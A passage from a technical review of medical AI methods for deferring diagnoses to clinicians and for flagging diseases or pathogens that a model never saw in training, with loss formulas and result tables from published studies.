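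Their alternative treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A network that chooses among K diagnoses gets K + 1 outputs, which sum to 1, and the loss for a training case is

−log(output for the true diagnosis) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(output for "defer").

The first term rewards the correct diagnosis. The second rewards deferring, but only on cases that the expert got right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the output for each diagnosis approaches its true probability divided by 1 + e(x), and the output for "defer" approaches e(x)/(1 + e(x)). In the referral example without the fee, the outputs are 0.30/1.5 = 20% for the model's leading diagnosis and 0.50/1.5 = 33% for deferring to the specialist centre, so the system defers. With the general practitioner as the expert, they are 27% and 9%, so the system answers. A surrogate is a loss that a computer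 can minimise in place of the error count. This one is "consistent" because minimising it leads to the same choices as the best rule. A more general version can include fees and other costs.

Training one network to predict the diagnosis and another to predict whether the expert will be right is also consistent, but it needs more data than a single network, and the classifier can't concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories, the two-network method reached 62.3% accuracy and the single network reached 70.1%.

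### Adding uncertainty

Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) gave the rejector more information in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. They trained 50 copies of a diagnostic network from different random starting points. A second, smaller network received the 50 predictions and two measures of their uncertainty, and either gave a diagnosis or deferred. Its loss was Mozannar and Sontag's with an adjustable weight on the "defer" term.

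The table compares learning to defer with and without the uncertainty information, at settings where both methods had the same F1 score on the patients they did not defer to a clinician. F1 combines the share of positive calls that are correct with the share of actual positive cases that the system finds.

| Condition | F1 with no deferral | F1 on the patients kept | Deferred without uncertainty | Deferred with uncertainty |
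|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, from discharge summaries | 0.74 | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Any other serious illness, from insurance records | 0.70 | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |
| Fluid around the lung, from X-rays | 0.84 | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Collapsed lung, from X-rays | 0.63 | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |

Deferring whenever the 50 networks disagreed did not work on the X-rays, because all 50 agreed on every image, including those they got wrong. The smaller network was still able to use differences in how strongly they agreed.

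Two methods with equal F1 scores can differ greatly in how many affected patients they find. Among the collapsed lung cases that each method kept rather than deferring to a clinician, the method without uncertainty found 42% and the method with uncertainty found 85%. With a sensitivity of 42%, the standard F1 score for affected patients can be at most 0.59. The reported 0.84 is consistent with a score calculated for patients without the condition.

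Liu and colleagues also had no expert readings. They assumed a constant penalty for deferring, so their system learned when to abstain without any information about whether a particular doctor would do better.

### CoDoC: deferral added to a finished model

Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they cannot retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that needs nothing from such software except its confidence score. CoDoC uses past cases with known scores, clinicians' decisions and confirmed results to estimate how the scores are distributed for each combination of true result and clinical opinion. It then works out at which scores the clinicians are more likely to be right than the software, and sends new cases with those scores to the clinicians. A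 hospital can choose how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

The estimates have to be smoothed because there are few confirmed cancers. Without smoothing, many cut-offs can fit past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones.

The breast screening tests used real clinical decisions. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the system correctly clears. The table gives the settings meant to reduce false alarms.

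| Screening data | Clinicians: sensitivity / specificity | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, two readers and arbitration | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| First US dataset, one reader | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 50.0% / 91.2% |
| Second US dataset, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |

In the UK data, false alarms fell from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer (about 21%). The published summary reports a 25% reduction and a 66% cut in clinicians' workload. At a different setting, CoDoC instead raised sensitivity to 71.0%, with specificity at 95.1%. These results are retrospective, since the researchers combined the software's scores with decisions that radiologists had already made.

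For tuberculosis, Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial systems on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them while keeping sensitivity about the same. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the software's score could have produced a significant improvement. Deferral helps only if the score separates cases where the software does better from cases where the clinician does.

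CoDoC learns from far fewer examples than a diagnostic network, but it still needed a fair number to make decisions about one common disease. Its UK training set had 12,169 screening cases, 243 of them cancers, and the researchers used about 48,600 more cases to choose among versions. CoDoC also receives only one score per patient, so it must treat a rare disease and a common one identically if they produce the same score.

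### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later theory concerns the losses. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) reports that the 2020 loss and a 2022 successor could miss a perfect solution even when the chosen class of models contained one. It presents losses that avoid this problem and remain consistent in the original sense. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the guarantees to several experts, both when the classifier and the rejector are trained together and when the classifier is already trained.

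Tests with real clinicians' readings have been much rarer. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) describe the test in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* as the first on medical data with human readings, although CoDoC had already used recorded readings of mammograms. They used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI help. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, the radiologists on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. Standard learning to defer only matched the AI alone, at 92.0%.

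The researchers then added a third option of sending the case to a radiologist along with the AI's suggestion. The best version reached 97.5% while sending 38% of cases to a radiologist. A simple network that predicted whether each option would be right did better than one trained with a formal surrogate loss, whose best result was 94.4%. On two larger X-ray datasets, standard learning to defer did beat the AI and the radiologists, but there the researchers had simulated the AI's predictions and the effect of its help.

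In Sun and colleagues' results, the rejector reached 97.5% even when its only input was the name of the finding in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, and adding the image did not improve on this. It had learned which option to choose for each of 14 named findings. When a patient has an undiagnosed rare disease, the disease's name is not available as an input, and there may be no record of how each option has performed on it.

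Human accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's method feeds the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers into the rejector, the component that decides whether to defer. It did better than standard learning to defer in tests on photographs, X-rays and hate speech, all with simulated experts. In practice, the method would need prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, but patients with a rare disease may wait years for a confirmed diagnosis.

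### Too few expert decisions on rare diseases

In the referral example, the hospital knew that the specialist centre was right half the time. Suppose instead that it had to estimate the centre's accuracy from ten past cases of the disease, five of which the centre had diagnosed correctly. The 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 81%. Referral is worthwhile only if the accuracy is above 40%, so ten cases are too few to determine whether the hospital should refer. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take nearly 100 cases. A disease that affects fewer than one person in a million has fewer than 70 patients in the UK, and they do not all go to the same centre.

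Mozannar and Sontag's theory suggests that learning when to defer to a fallible expert takes more data than learning when to abstain. When expert decisions are scarce, they train a model on the cases that have them, use it to predict whether the expert would be wrong on the rest, and then train the full system on both sets. With 5,000 images that had human labels and 50,000 that did not, this method reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for two separately trained models and 95.2% for the humans alone. But the 5,000 images covered only ten categories, an average of 500 each, and the expert was simulated by averaging many people's labels of everyday objects. With two or three expert decisions per disease, the model would mostly have to infer the expert's accuracy on one disease from their accuracy on others.

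Pooling the decisions of several experts gives more data. Madras and colleagues suggested it because people tend to make similar mistakes, and Sun and colleagues had to do it because different radiologists had read different images. But for rare diseases, pooling can hide the most important difference, which is between generalists and specialists. In the example, pooling equal numbers of decisions from the general practitioner and the specialist centre would give a combined expert who is right 30% of the time, the same as the model. If there were any fee for referral, the system would then never refer anyone.

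A third remedy is to train the system to assess a new expert from a few examples of their work. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor and colleagues, 2024), cited by Mou and colleagues, trains a system across many experts so that it can adapt to one it has never encountered. This would help when a new doctor resembles the doctors it was trained on, but much less with a rare disease. Two specialists might each have diagnosed nine of ten common cases correctly, though only one has ever seen the rare disease. The system could not tell from those records which specialist to choose. A directory of which centres treat which diseases would be more useful.

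The records can also overstate a specialist's accuracy. If the only confirmation of a diagnosis is the specialist's own opinion, the specialist will appear to be right every time. A later genetic test avoids this, but only for patients who get the right test.

For a disease new to medicine, there are no past decisions to learn from. A system trained before COVID-19 would have estimated p(x) and e(x) for the first patients from older cases of viral pneumonia. It might have rated both highly, even though neither the model nor the doctor could have named the disease. Correct estimates wouldn't have solved the problem either. If both probabilities are zero, the expected loss is 1 for answering and 1 + f for deferring, so the rule selects the model's wrong answer to avoid the fee. The standard loss does not reward recognising that the disease is unknown, isolating the patient or ordering the sequencing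 that might identify it. A system would need those as separate actions with their own losses, and past cases offer little basis for setting them.

### DoC: deciding when to commit during a consultation

The methods described so far make one decision about a complete record. *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) instead trains a small language model to follow a conversation between patients and medical staff. After every two utterances, the model either names a diagnosis or waits. The paper calls waiting "defer", but the system doesn't pass the case to anyone. Clinicians are in charge throughout, and the model only follows the conversation.

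The training conversations include a final diagnosis but don't show when it became clear. The researchers therefore had a diagnostic model make eight guesses at each point in a conversation. They defined the commitment point as the earliest point, after the opening exchanges, from which at least 75% of the guesses were right all the way to the end. They then retrained the model on the later parts of the conversations and repeated the process as long as the commitment points moved earlier without a loss of accuracy. DoC first learned to imitate these decisions, then trained on whole conversations with rewards for committing early, being right the first time and staying right afterwards.

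The reward for the first diagnosis was 1 if it was right, −4.5 if it was wrong and −1.5 if the model never gave one. Based on these rewards alone, giving a diagnosis is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds about 55%, which is another form of Chow's rule.

Ge and colleagues tested DoC on 60 simulated emergency calls and 69 medical history-taking conversations, and compared it with much larger general-purpose models.

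| Measure | DoC | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, emergency calls | 76.7% | 82.8% | 75.0% |
| First diagnosis right, history-taking | 51.2% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong or withdrawn after committing, emergency calls | 16.4% | 17.9% | 18.1% |
| Wrong or withdrawn after committing, history-taking | 48.3% | 52.7% | 53.9% |

DoC typically committed to a diagnosis about a fifth of the way through an emergency call. On these calls, 83% of its waits came at points where a forced diagnosis would have been wrong. But it waited at only 34.7% of the points where its diagnosis would have been wrong, and named a diagnosis at the rest. Claude Opus 5 waited at 32.5% of the points where its own diagnosis would have been wrong, and GPT-6 Sol at 22.9%.

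One clinician with emergency medical training also worked through the 60 calls. In the run used for this comparison, DoC's first diagnosis was right in 75.0% of calls and the clinician's in 68.3%, but by the end of the calls the clinician was right in 90.0% and DoC in 80.0%. The clinician rated DoC's behaviour as helpful in 35 calls, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. In one of the harmful cases, DoC never suggested low blood sugar, even though the crew measured a blood sugar of 52 and gave the patient glucose. In another, DoC correctly named heat stroke, but did so before anyone had established how long the patient had been outside.

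Ge and colleagues did not test rare diseases as a group. Six of the 69 history-taking conversations had a diagnosis that was missing from the training conversations, but these diagnoses included measles, bronchiolitis and sleep apnoea, and all six were on the list of 33 the model could choose from. Six cases would also be too few to measure how well the model waits.

The training method also does little to teach DoC to withhold a diagnosis when a disease is unfamiliar. If the diagnostic model never settled on the right answer during a training conversation, the researchers set the end of the conversation as the point to commit to a diagnosis, so every conversation finished with one. DoC was therefore never trained on an example in which the correct response was to reach the end without a diagnosis.

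## Image classifiers tested on diseases left out of training

Medical imaging researchers can create the kind of case that DoC's training lacked, where none of the available diagnoses is right. They take images with confirmed diagnoses, train a model on some of the diseases, and test it on new patients, including some whose diseases they left out of training. They then check whether the warning score, which is meant to flag patients for someone else to look at, is higher for patients with the left-out diseases than for the rest.

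The warning score can be as simple as 1 minus the model's top probability. Most studies report the score's AUROC for separating diseases left out of training from those included.

### Strange images and strange diseases

A model trained on photographs of the retina might receive a holiday photo or a scan from another kind of eye camera. Researchers call these "far" out-of-distribution cases. A "near" case is an ordinary retinal photograph of a patient whose disease was missing from the training data. It is harder to detect because almost everything else in the photograph resembles the training images.

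Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, tested a model that flagged 96.2% to 99.8% of images that weren't retinal photographs, but only 82.3% and 86.7% of the photographs in two sets showing diseases it hadn't learned. Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, describe the same pattern in an earlier benchmark by Cao and colleagues. The benchmark included unrelated images, badly taken images and well-taken images of unseen diseases, and the detection methods performed poorly on the unseen diseases.

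A method's performance on everyday photographs is also a poor guide to its performance on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 detection methods on tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans, and concluded that choosing the methods that scored best on benchmarks of everyday photographs would probably give worse results.

Even "near" covers different kinds of tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) holds out a set of classes when a dataset has many, but when a dataset has only two, the task is to separate healthy from diseased. A model could do that well and still be unable to tell a new disease from a known one.

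### Models with no examples of the unfamiliar

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks to tell melanomas from moles. On standard tests, the networks did as well as dermatologists or better. The researchers then tested the networks on two kinds of lesion missing from the training data, actinic keratoses (rough patches from sun damage) and seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless growths).

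The main model was less confident about the keratoses than about moles, as it should have been. But it was about as confident about them as about real melanomas, with no statistically significant difference for either type. A confidence threshold that accepted most melanoma diagnoses would therefore have accepted a similar share of the keratoses. The model's confidence was unreliable even on the two lesion types it was trained on. On images from a veterans' teledermatology service, its confidence implied 90.7% accuracy, but it achieved 77.2%.

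Young and colleagues also trained networks with the "gambler's loss", which gives a network the option to abstain during training. These networks did not reject keratoses more often than melanomas, and they were no better at selective prediction than the standard networks. A likely reason is that the training images still showed only melanomas and moles. The networks could learn to abstain on a blurry mole, but they had no examples of other lesions to learn from.

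Chest X-ray models can fail differently because many of them score each finding separately. The scores don't have to add up to 100%, so a patient with an unfamiliar disease can get a low score on everything. *CheXseen* (Shi, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) tested this using a collection of 224,316 X-rays. The researchers trained a model on three common findings (fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung) plus a "no disease" label, after removing every training image that showed any of six other findings, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung. The model tended to label patients who had only the removed findings as having no disease, an error that could send someone with a collapsed lung home.

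The effect was modest. On images showing only unseen findings, the model's AUROC for telling disease from no disease was 0.937, compared with 0.957 for a model trained on all the findings. The gap closed when Shi and colleagues put the removed images back without labels for their findings. Those images still lacked the "no disease" label, so the model could learn that they were abnormal.

Shi and colleagues then built a detector for the six findings by training a small classifier on the network's internal features, using 200 X-ray studies on which radiologists had marked the findings. Its average AUROC was 0.873 with features from the layer just before the output, and 0.860 with the output itself. The network therefore contained some information about unfamiliar findings that was missing from its final scores. However, the detector was trained on labelled examples of the same six findings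 it was tested on, so its AUROC doesn't show how well it would detect other findings.

### Rare skin conditions as training examples

Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used some rare conditions to teach a model to detect others. Their dataset had 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six ordinary photographs and a diagnosis pooled from several dermatologists. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases counted as known, and the other 199, some with only one case, as outliers.

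The researchers divided the 199 rare conditions among training (68), validation (66) and test (65). A model could learn what rare conditions look like in general, but every rare condition in the test was new to it. The test set had 1,192 cases of common conditions and 937 of rare ones.

One existing way to use the rare training cases is outlier exposure, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the known conditions when it sees one. Another is to add a single abstention class, an extra output that means "none of these". Guha Roy and colleagues suspected that one class was too few because it would have to cover dozens of dissimilar conditions. They gave each of the 68 rare training conditions its own output, for a total of 94 outputs. The warning score is the sum of those 68 outputs.

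Their "hierarchical outlier detection" loss has two parts:

loss = −log(probability of the true condition) + 0.1 × −log(total probability of its group)

The group is either the 26 common conditions or the 68 rare ones. Suppose that for a training photograph of a rare condition, the model gives 5% to the right condition, 35% to the other 67 rare ones and 60% to the common ones. With natural logarithms, the first part of the loss is 3.00. The rare group has 40% in total, so the second part adds 0.1 × 0.92, for a loss of 3.09. If the model moves 20 points from the common conditions to the wrong rare ones, the loss falls to 3.05 because the model is more confident that the condition is rare, even though it still gives the right one only 5%.

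Adding up the probabilities of the 68 rare outputs is useful at test time, when none of those outputs can be correct. An unseen condition might average 1% per output, which looks negligible, but the warning score would be the total, 68%.

The table compares the methods. The third column gives the share of common cases that a method flags when set to flag 95% of the unseen ones. The last column gives accuracy on the common conditions when the model answers every case.

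| Method | AUROC | Common cases flagged | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Distance from the training cases | 0.681 | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One abstention class | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 68 abstention classes, first part of the loss only | 0.783 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 abstention classes, full loss | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |
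| Ensemble of five networks | 0.830 | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Most of the gain over a single abstention class came from splitting that class into several. The group term in the loss helped only at a low weight. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced accuracy on the common conditions to 50.5% and AUROC to 0.713, about the same AUROC as without any rare training cases.

Training on a wider variety of rare conditions also helped. With 17 conditions, the AUROC was 0.731, barely better than with none. It rose to 0.774 with 34 conditions, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. More conditions would probably have raised it further, though the gains were shrinking.

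To build the ensemble, the researchers trained 40 networks that differed in their loss, random starting point and pretraining images. An automatic search then picked the five that worked best together on the validation set. All five used the new loss. Three had been pretrained on a huge collection of everyday photographs and two on unlabelled skin photographs. The ensemble did best on the conditions that dermatologists rated most dangerous if untreated, with an AUROC of 0.892, but that group had only 64 test cases.

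Even the ensemble would be hard to use at a strict setting. Flagging 95% of the unseen cases would also flag 61.4% of the common ones, leaving the model to diagnose about 460 of the 1,192 common cases. About 47 unseen cases would still go unflagged and be misdiagnosed.

Guha Roy and colleagues weighed these errors against each other using a cost matrix that a dermatologist checked. A wrong diagnosis carries a penalty of 1, including any diagnosis given to a patient with an unseen condition. Abstaining carries a penalty of 0.5 for a common condition and none for an unseen one. This resembles Chow's rule, except that the penalty for deferring depends on the patient's disease. The ensemble had a lower penalty than a simpler ensemble with one abstention class at every detection rate, and its penalty was lowest when it flagged 92% of the unseen cases. Setting no penalty for abstaining on an unseen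 condition assumes that the referral helps.

Retinal scans cost more to acquire and label than skin photographs, so it is harder to collect scans of dozens of rare conditions. Araújo and colleagues therefore studied how few examples would be enough. Their model sorted scans into normal retinas and three stages of macular degeneration, and the outliers were diabetic swelling, blocked veins and Stargardt disease, an inherited condition. With eight example scans per outlier disease, and a score based on how far a scan's internal features lay from those of the known classes, the AUROC reached 0.937. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.830 for skin, because the outlier diseases were very rare in the training data but not absent.

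### An uncertainty threshold for retinal photographs

Wang and colleagues' retinal model doesn't need outlier examples. A standard classifier's probabilities add up to 100% even when the evidence for every disease is weak. Wang and colleagues used an "evidential" network, which instead estimates an amount of evidence for each category. Araújo and colleagues give the usual formula for the uncertainty of such a network with K categories:

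uncertainty = K / (K + total evidence)

With nine categories and no evidence for any of them, the uncertainty is 9/9 = 1. If the evidence totals 81, it is 9/90 = 0.1. An image whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold goes to an ophthalmologist.

Wang and colleagues tested the threshold on three sets of images showing only the nine categories the model had learned.

| Test images | F1, standard model | F1, new model on all images | F1, new model below the threshold | Images referred |
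|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 92.2% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 9.8% |
| Another source | 80.7% | 87.2% | 97.0% | 23.2% |
| Early or ambiguous disease | 64.7% | 77.2% | 91.9% | 47.6% |

The threshold kept F1 above 90% in all three sets, but the referral rate rose from a tenth of the images to almost half. The fairest comparison of unseen and known diseases uses photographs from the same outside source. Of these, the model referred 82.3% of the 502 images with unseen diseases and 23.2% of the 435 with known ones. It gave the other 89 images of unseen diseases a wrong diagnosis with low uncertainty.

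An ophthalmologist who receives a referral also can't tell from the score whether the patient has early glaucoma or a disease outside the model's nine categories. On these same 502 images, a simpler measure, the entropy of a standard model's output, did slightly better than the new one. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many categories.

### Image foundation models in 2025 and 2026

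The networks in these experiments are now old. Newer systems build on foundation models, which learn general features from very large image collections and then need only a small add-on, or adapter, for each task. Many recent tests focus more on whether such a model can recognise a rare disease than on whether it would flag one left out of its training.

RayDINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, learned from 840,000 images without any labels. Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, compared it with five other models on 26 labels. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of images a model flags that have the finding, averaged over all thresholds. A model that ranked images at random would get a value equal to the finding's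 frequency.

| Findings | Share of images | RayDINO | Next best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (9) | over 10% | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| Uncommon (11) | 1% to 10% | 0.235 | 0.205 |
| Rare (6) | under 1% | 0.227 | 0.161 |

RayDINO's lead is largest on the rare findings, where its score of 0.227 is more than twenty times the chance level. Even so, most alarms for a rare finding would be false at a typical threshold. In a separate test on badly placed tubes and catheters, which made up 3.9% of the cases, RayDINO scored 0.486 and the next best model 0.171.

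The researchers trained the adapters with all 26 labels, so these findings were rare but not missing from training. In the paper's test on COVID-19, which was absent from RayDINO's original training, the adapter also received labelled examples. The test shows that RayDINO's features work for a new disease, but not that the model would have flagged the first patients.

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that did withhold labels. Teams received 142,928 chest X-rays labelled for 30 common and less common findings, then had to detect six others. They knew the names of the six but could not train on labelled images of them. The leading systems used models that had learned to match X-rays with text, so they could compare an image with a phrase such as "enlarged thyroid". The winner's average precision, a measure closely related to the one used in the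 RayDINO tests, was 0.432 over the six findings. The best result on the 30 known labels was 0.585.

| Unseen finding | Share of test images | Winner's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 71.1% | 0.878 |
| Bulla (air pocket in the lung) | 9.4% | 0.640 |
| Goitre (enlarged thyroid) | 9.4% | 0.617 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 6.5% | 0.305 |
| Osteopenia (low bone density) | 3.6% | 0.127 |
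| Infarction (tissue death from lost blood supply) | 0.8% | 0.023 |

A random ranking would score about 0.71 on scoliosis, so the winner's 0.878 there is less impressive than its 0.617 on goitre. At its preset threshold, the winning system detected, on average, only 10% of the cases of each finding. The runner-up detected 49%, but fewer than one in five of its positive calls were right. Every test image showed at least one of the six findings, so the competition couldn't measure whether a system would distinguish those six from the 30 it was trained on.

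The competition also shows how unstable scores become for the rarest findings. On known findings with a frequency below 0.1%, the winner averaged 0.826 and the other five teams averaged between 0.038 and 0.381. On one of these findings, air and fluid together around the lung, the winner scored a perfect 1.000 and the runner-up scored 0.013. A finding that rare would be expected in only one or two of the 1,400 test images, so one image can decide the score.

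In other fields, recent systems need very few examples. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested pathology foundation models on sarcomas, a group of rare cancers, and on tumours that resemble them. One model, TITAN, did well after training on one slide per diagnosis, while others needed several. *SkinGPT-X* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that outperformed both a specialised skin model and general medical models on 564 cases of eight rare skin diseases. In both studies, the correct diagnosis was always one of the options.

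*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating uncertainty on more than 242,000 retinal photographs covering three common eye diseases. No method was best for every disease and model, and methods that needed more computation did not consistently beat a simple confidence score. Foundation models built for the retina were not reliably more trustworthy either. If the ranking of methods changes between three common diseases, a hospital has little reason to expect the best method for those diseases to also be best for one it has never tested.

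### From the test set to the clinic

Tests with held-back diseases work well for comparing methods, since every method is tested on the same patients. They can also expose failures: Young and colleagues needed only two extra kinds of lesion to show that their model's confidence did not protect against unfamiliar ones. Good results are harder to apply to a hospital, partly because researchers can hold back only diseases for which they already have labelled images. *CXR-LT 2024*, a report on the previous round of the X-ray competition, cites an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct findings in radiology, while Shi and colleagues held back six.

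The selection of cases can also make the task easier. Guha Roy and colleagues removed cases with more than one condition or more than one leading diagnosis, which are the cases where a clinic would most need help. They point out that their test was also harder than practice in one way, because some of the rare conditions that reach a clinic would be among the 68 the model had trained on.

It is also hard to be sure that a foundation model's training data included no images of a disease. Two of the networks in Guha Roy and colleagues' ensemble were first trained on a collection that included unlabelled photographs from skin cancer clinics, and nobody had recorded which conditions those photographs showed. They may have included some of the 65 test conditions. A model trained on unlabelled images of a disease may separate it from other diseases more easily than a model trained on no images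 of it.

The share of unseen conditions also affects whether abstaining scores better than answering. Unseen conditions made up 44% of Guha Roy and colleagues' test cases, compared with about 20% of the collection the cases came from. Under the cost matrix, abstaining on every test case would incur a total penalty of 596, while having the ensemble answer every case would incur about 1,220, so the test strongly favours caution. With 20% unseen conditions, the two policies would incur about the same penalty.

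In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on common findings in gut biopsies and tested whether it would catch everything rarer. Their mix of common and rare cases was closer to that seen in practice. According to The Pathologist's *AI Versus GI Disease*, the ten most frequent diagnoses made up 90% of the cases, and 56 rarer diseases, including cancers, made up the other 10%. A single new disease would account for a far smaller share, so most of the patients flagged by even a good detector would have a known condition.

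## Tests on new and outbreak pathogens

### Bacteria discovered after a cut-off date

In the imaging tests, researchers chose which diseases to hold back, but bacteria can be held back by date of discovery, so that a model faces organisms nobody had described when its training data ended. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark this way in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained their models on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, tuned their methods on 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and kept 60 later classes for the final test. They cut the genomes into fragments of 250 DNA letters, a common length for sequencing machines, and scored each fragment separately.

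One way to spot unfamiliar DNA is to measure how probable it is under a model of familiar DNA. Ren and colleagues trained a network to predict each letter from the letters before it, then multiplied the probabilities of all 250 letters in a fragment to get its likelihood. Fragments from new bacteria should have lower likelihoods than those from familiar bacteria, but the likelihoods of the two groups largely overlapped, with an AUROC of 0.626.

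The main problem was that likelihood depended heavily on GC content, the share of DNA letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A fragment from a new bacterium could therefore score highly because of its overall mix of letters, without containing any pattern typical of the known classes.

To correct for this, the researchers trained a second, "background" network on the same DNA after randomly replacing some of the letters. Replacing 10% to 20% usually worked well. The replacements destroy most of the longer patterns but leave much of the general composition, so the background network learns little else. The new score is

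log(likelihood under the main model) − log(likelihood under the background model).

Two invented fragments show the effect.

| Fragment | Main model | Background model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bacterium, low GC content | −340 | −346 | 6 |
| New bacterium, high GC content | −330 | −331 | 1 |

The new bacterium looks more familiar than the known one when scored by the main model alone, but the subtraction reverses the order. Like the margin between two candidate diagnoses, the subtraction cancels a shared part of the score, but here the second number comes from a separate model. It can therefore remove the effect of composition and keep the evidence that no known pattern fits.

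The last column below gives the share of known fragments that each method flags when set to detect 80% of the new ones.

| Method | AUROC | Known fragments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.626 | 66.1% |
| Classifier's top probability | 0.634 | 66.9% |
| Distance from the training classes | 0.525 | 74.7% |
| Average of 20 classifiers | 0.695 | 57.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.755 | 47.4% |

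The likelihood ratio did best, but it still flagged nearly half of the known fragments. The same method scored 0.994 at telling pictures of clothing from handwritten digits, another flattering result from an easy image test. New bacteria genetically distant from the known classes were easier to detect than close relatives.

A real sample would usually contain many fragments of the same bacterium, so a laboratory could combine weak evidence from each. The laboratory would also need a way to decide which new bacteria matter, because an alarm for every one would sound almost constantly. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown.

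### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

COVID-19 let imaging researchers make a similar split by date. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Viral Pneumonia Screening on Chest X-rays Using Confidence-Aware Anomaly Detection*, trained a model on X-rays that 390 township hospitals had taken during 2019. The X-rays came from 5,977 patients with viral pneumonia, 18,619 with other pneumonia and 18,774 healthy people.

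Training pushed anomaly scores towards 0 for healthy people and patients with non-viral pneumonia, and to 5 or more for patients with viral pneumonia. A second part of the network estimated whether the score was reliable for each image. The system flagged patients for further examination if their anomaly score was high or its estimated reliability was low.

The researchers then tested it on 106 COVID-19 patients and 107 healthy controls from March 2020. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

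| Model | COVID-19 patients flagged | Controls flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 48 of 106 | 6 of 107 | 0.745 |
| Classifier with reliability check | 74 of 106 | 36 of 107 | 0.749 |
| Anomaly detector | 59 of 106 | 10 of 107 | 0.830 |
| Anomaly detector with reliability check | 76 of 106 | 28 of 107 | 0.836 |

The full system had a sensitivity of 71.7% and a specificity of 73.8%. Adding the reliability check detected 17 more patients but also produced 18 more false alarms, and the AUROC barely changed. At the same setting, the system had detected 93.0% of the familiar viral pneumonias, so its sensitivity was about 21 percentage points lower on the new disease. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest that some patients had no visible lung changes yet, and they cite a sensitivity of 69% for radiologists.

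This is a weaker test of novelty than the dates suggest. The model was trained on thousands of cases of viral pneumonia, and it flagged COVID-19 to the extent that COVID-19 looked like them. A flag meant "probably viral pneumonia", which the doctors in Wuhan had already worked out.

In the main experiment of *Anomaly Detection Approach to Identify Early Cases in a Pandemic*, Khan, Khoshbakhtian and Ashraf (2020) trained an autoencoder only on images of healthy chests. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image (here to 128 numbers) and then rebuilds it. This one should rebuild images of diseased chests badly, so the size of the error serves as the warning score. The AUROC for separating COVID-19 patients from healthy people was 0.765.

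When the researchers added other pneumonias to the training images and to the "normal" test group, the AUROC fell to 0.690. When both included only pneumonia patients, it was 0.678. These lower figures better reflect hospital use, since few people who get a chest X-ray for a cough and fever are healthy.

### Disease or image source?

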